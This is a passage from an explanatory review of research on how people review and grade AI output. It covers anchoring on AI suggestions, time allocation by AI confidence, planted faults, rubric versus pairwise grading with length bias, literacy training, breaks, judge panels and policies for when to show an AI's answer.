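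When the AI was wrong, workers picked its ingredient 64% of the time if the suggestion appeared at once and 48% of the time with the three other designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate suggestion, 27% with the other designs and 49% with no AI. Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same, at 56% with the immediate suggestion and 57% with the other designs, which implies that the other designs lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people think, but not having them judge first in particular.

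Workers also found these designs more complicated. Only people who enjoy demanding thought clearly benefited on the harder measure, which was getting both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool that showed its findings either at the start or after the radiologist had given a provisional reading. Those who gave a provisional reading agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

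This fits the objection that experts can become committed to defending their first answer. Yaniv's participants also made better use of other people's estimates when they had no chance to form their own. How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. A team that needs reference labels can keep the first answers and use the AI only to flag cases for review. A doctor treating a patient needs the best final answer, which resisting good advice can prevent. *WhoSaidIt* partly avoided the problem by giving disagreements to a second person, who had no first answer to defend.

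### More time where the AI is likely to be wrong

If people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon, giving them more time should reduce anchoring. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 47 crowd workers to use facts such as past failures and absences to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers then judged 36 new cases, each shown with an AI prediction. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction in eight of these cases.

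Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions regardless of the time limit, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to reject any prediction. The trend was only just statistically significant.

Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time among cases. If extra time raises accuracy only when the AI is unsure, the best plan is to spend as little time as possible on the cases where the AI is confident and the rest on the unsure ones. They tested this plan on 479 crowd workers, who knew three facts about each student that the AI did not.

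| Time per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds, no AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| 25 seconds if the AI was unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence on screen | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone barely helped workers on cases where the AI was wrong and unsure. They did better when they also knew that it was unsure, but they still scored 18 points below people who had never seen its answer. No group saw the AI's confidence without getting extra time, so the confidence label alone may explain the improvement. Workers who got more time on unsure cases without knowing why agreed less with the AI's confident predictions, perhaps because they had spent most of their time looking at its weakest ones.

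The plan takes no more time in total, but it requires an AI that can identify when it is likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues studied trained tutors, not experts, and the tutors also made more mistakes when they saw a wrong AI verdict than when they had no AI.

### Planted faults and bursts of frequent faults

Planting faults among the outputs is meant to counter the prevalence effect, because a reviewer who sees faults more often should need less evidence to reject an output. Many airports similarly use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener the threat was artificial.

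Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had measured the prevalence effect in 2005, tested remedies in 2007 with volunteers who searched simulated luggage. Several failed. The successful one interrupted long stretches of rare targets with short bursts of common targets, during which volunteers learned after each answer whether they were right. They kept the lower threshold for reporting a target that they had adopted during the bursts when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

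Lowering the criterion also produces more false alarms. If 1% of outputs are faulty, the reviewer in the earlier example would catch about 4 more faults in every 1,000 outputs by lowering the criterion from 1.13 to 0, but would also reject about 129 more sound outputs. The bursts are worthwhile only if a missed fault does at least 34 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

Some of this probably carries over to AI review. Zouhar's translators accepted fewer of the AI's error marks just after a damaged passage, and the programmers who supervised a coding agent caught more silent defects after seeing their results on the first three tasks. But planted faults take much more time to review in AI output, because a lawyer may need 20 minutes for a memo while a screener needs only seconds for a bag. Realistic faults are also harder to make for AI review than for bag screening, where a picture of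 a knife is enough. An invented legal error may be cruder than the ones an AI makes, and reviewers who practise on crude errors may learn to look for those.

Planted faults can be used to estimate how many real faults reviewers miss, even if they don't improve anyone's attention. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted faults, or 60%, and also find 12 real ones. There were then probably about 20 real faults, and the reviewers missed about 8. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 missed faults to 14, and the estimate assumes that the real faults were as easy to spot as the planted ones.

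### Rubrics or direct comparison

Asking graders which of two outputs is better avoids some biases of scoring, since a grader whose scale drifts can still pick the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubrics, using 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, in response to prompts asking for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and similar qualities. The lawyers alternated between methods, scoring three answers to one task with a rubric written by legal experts, then comparing three answers to the next task in pairs.

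The lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality in 66.9% of direct comparisons, but their rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. The rubrics may have measured something other than the quality the researchers had varied. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, a better and a worse answer earned the same points.

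But the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues made the weaker answer the longer one in 300 pairs. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 800, the model wrote a new weaker answer of about 2,200 words. Twelve of the lawyers then judged these versions of pairs they had judged before, and their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

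Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L, then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437,

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two thirds of the lawyers' preference for excellent answers would then go with length, though with only 12 lawyers the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

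Preferring longer legal answers isn't necessarily a bias, because they may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have been better in substance as well as longer. But lawyers who decide in two minutes may also use length as a shortcut. The rubric scores hardly tracked the answers' intended quality, and ranking the answers by length gave almost the same order as ranking them by intended quality, so the scores can't have followed length closely either. This counts in favour of rubrics, but the researchers did not repeat the length test with them.

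Comparison has another cost. It always produces a winner, even when both answers are unacceptable, and it doesn't record why one lost.

### Warnings and training

Warnings and lessons are easy to give, and are meant to reduce over-reliance on AI in general. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a short introduction.

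Students who had read the full text adopted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, as the data fit anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. But they also ignored 37% of ChatGPT's correct answers, compared with 19% for the others, a statistically significant difference. In signal detection terms, the text made students more suspicious, lowering their criterion from about 0.5 to 0.2. It did not improve their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which may have fallen from about 0.7 to 0.4.

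Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau got a similar result when they urged people to distrust an AI that helped them classify geometric shapes. Urging distrust did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study.

Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop made middle-school students better at judging whether an AI's answers were correct. The workshop lasted far longer than Puppart and Aru's own text, but the studies differ in too many ways to show that length explains the better result.

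None of these lessons involved experts, and the trial Sánchez describes, in which physicians had AI training, had no untrained group for comparison. In *Bias in the Loop*, bonuses made no meaningful difference, and workers accepted more errors when they had to type in a correction.

### Breaks and workload limits

No one seems to have tested scheduled breaks for people who grade AI output, and evidence from other jobs gives little reason to expect a large benefit. The Swedish nurses rated calls much the same before and after breaks, and airport screeners who stopped after 20 minutes found no more simulated threats than those who could go on for an hour.

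The English breast-screening trial tested an easy alternative to breaks. Some pairs of readers took the cases in opposite orders, so that no woman's case came late in the order for both readers. These pairs found no more cancers than pairs who used the same order.

Breaks could also increase false alarms. Suppose frequent breaks kept the Norwegian radiologists at the level of their 60th reading instead of their 300th. Among 1,000 women, six of them with cancer, the radiologists would flag about 0.3 more cancers and 16 more healthy women. The breaks would be justified only if an early diagnosis is worth about 50 false alarms.

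Limiting the number of items may help more than a break if it gives reviewers more time for each one. Researchers judging safety proposals for *TASTE* had ten minutes per proposal and agreed little better than chance, but nobody has tested whether 20 minutes would have helped.

### Several independent judges

Averaging several graders' scores reduces noise but does not remove a bias they all share.

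Majority voting can amplify a bias that judges share. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* gave about 17 judgments on each pair of quality levels in a task. If each lawyer independently prefers the better answer 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will prefer it about 93% of the time. When the lengths were reversed so that the excellent answer was the shorter one, each lawyer preferred it only 43.7% of the time, and a majority of 17 would prefer it about 30% of the time. If the longer answers really were worse, the panel would be wrong more often than a single lawyer.

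Errors can also be partly shared, for example when all graders have read the same AI draft. If each of n graders makes random errors with a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two graders' errors is r, the variance of the average is

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

When the correlation between graders' errors is r = 0.25, 16 graders provide only as much information as 3.4 independent ones, and adding more graders can never raise that figure above four. Graders should therefore record their scores before they talk to each other or see a shared suggestion.

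A team can sometimes turn a shared bias into noise by varying its cause. For contrast effects, it can show each grader the items in a separate random order. Averaging the grades can then remove the noise. This is expensive with experts, however. Yang and colleagues value the 242 hours their lawyers spent at about $48,500.

### When to show the AI's answer at all

The remedies so far take for granted that a person judges every case and, in most of them, sees the AI's answer at some point. In the January 2026 version of their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues asked which cases a person should judge and what that person should see. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following it would be right max(x, 1 − x) of the time. The AI should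 therefore decide alone whenever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x),

and a person should decide the rest. In the first part of the experiment, the AI came out ahead when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

The shape of V determines whether people should see x. Suppose half of the remaining statements have an x of 0.4 and half an x of 0.6. People who see these figures are right [V(0.4) + V(0.6)]/2 of the time, compared with V(0.5) for people who know only that the average is 0.5. Showing the figures is better if the curve of V bends upwards, as it did here. But the curve was nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so Agarwal and colleagues predicted that hiding the AI's answer in that range would hardly reduce accuracy.

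They then tested five policies on about 2,000 new online participants. In the table, statements that the AI decided alone count as taking zero time.

| Policy | Accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 |
| People judge everything and see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% | 45 |
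| People judge everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People judge everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so people added something. They added it on the unsure cases, where seeing the AI's probability gained them only 0.2 points, a difference that chance could explain. If people have to judge everything, showing them the AI's answer is clearly better than hiding it. The best statistical combination of the AI's probability and each person's own would have reached 75.3%, so a more elaborate procedure could have gained little more.

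These participants were not experts, and the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities to make them accurate, which few evaluation teams can do for the systems they grade. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study became less accurate when they saw uncertain predictions, so hiding those predictions from them might be better.

The policies also aim for correct decisions, which suits a newsroom or a hospital but not a benchmark. If the AI decides the cases it is confident about, its answers become the reference labels for those cases, and it scores 100% on them even when it is wrong. Labels from people who never saw the AI's answers would be less accurate but fairer. If those labels were right 68.9% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, an AI that is right 73.3% of the time would score only about 59%, but any equally accurate AI would get the same score.
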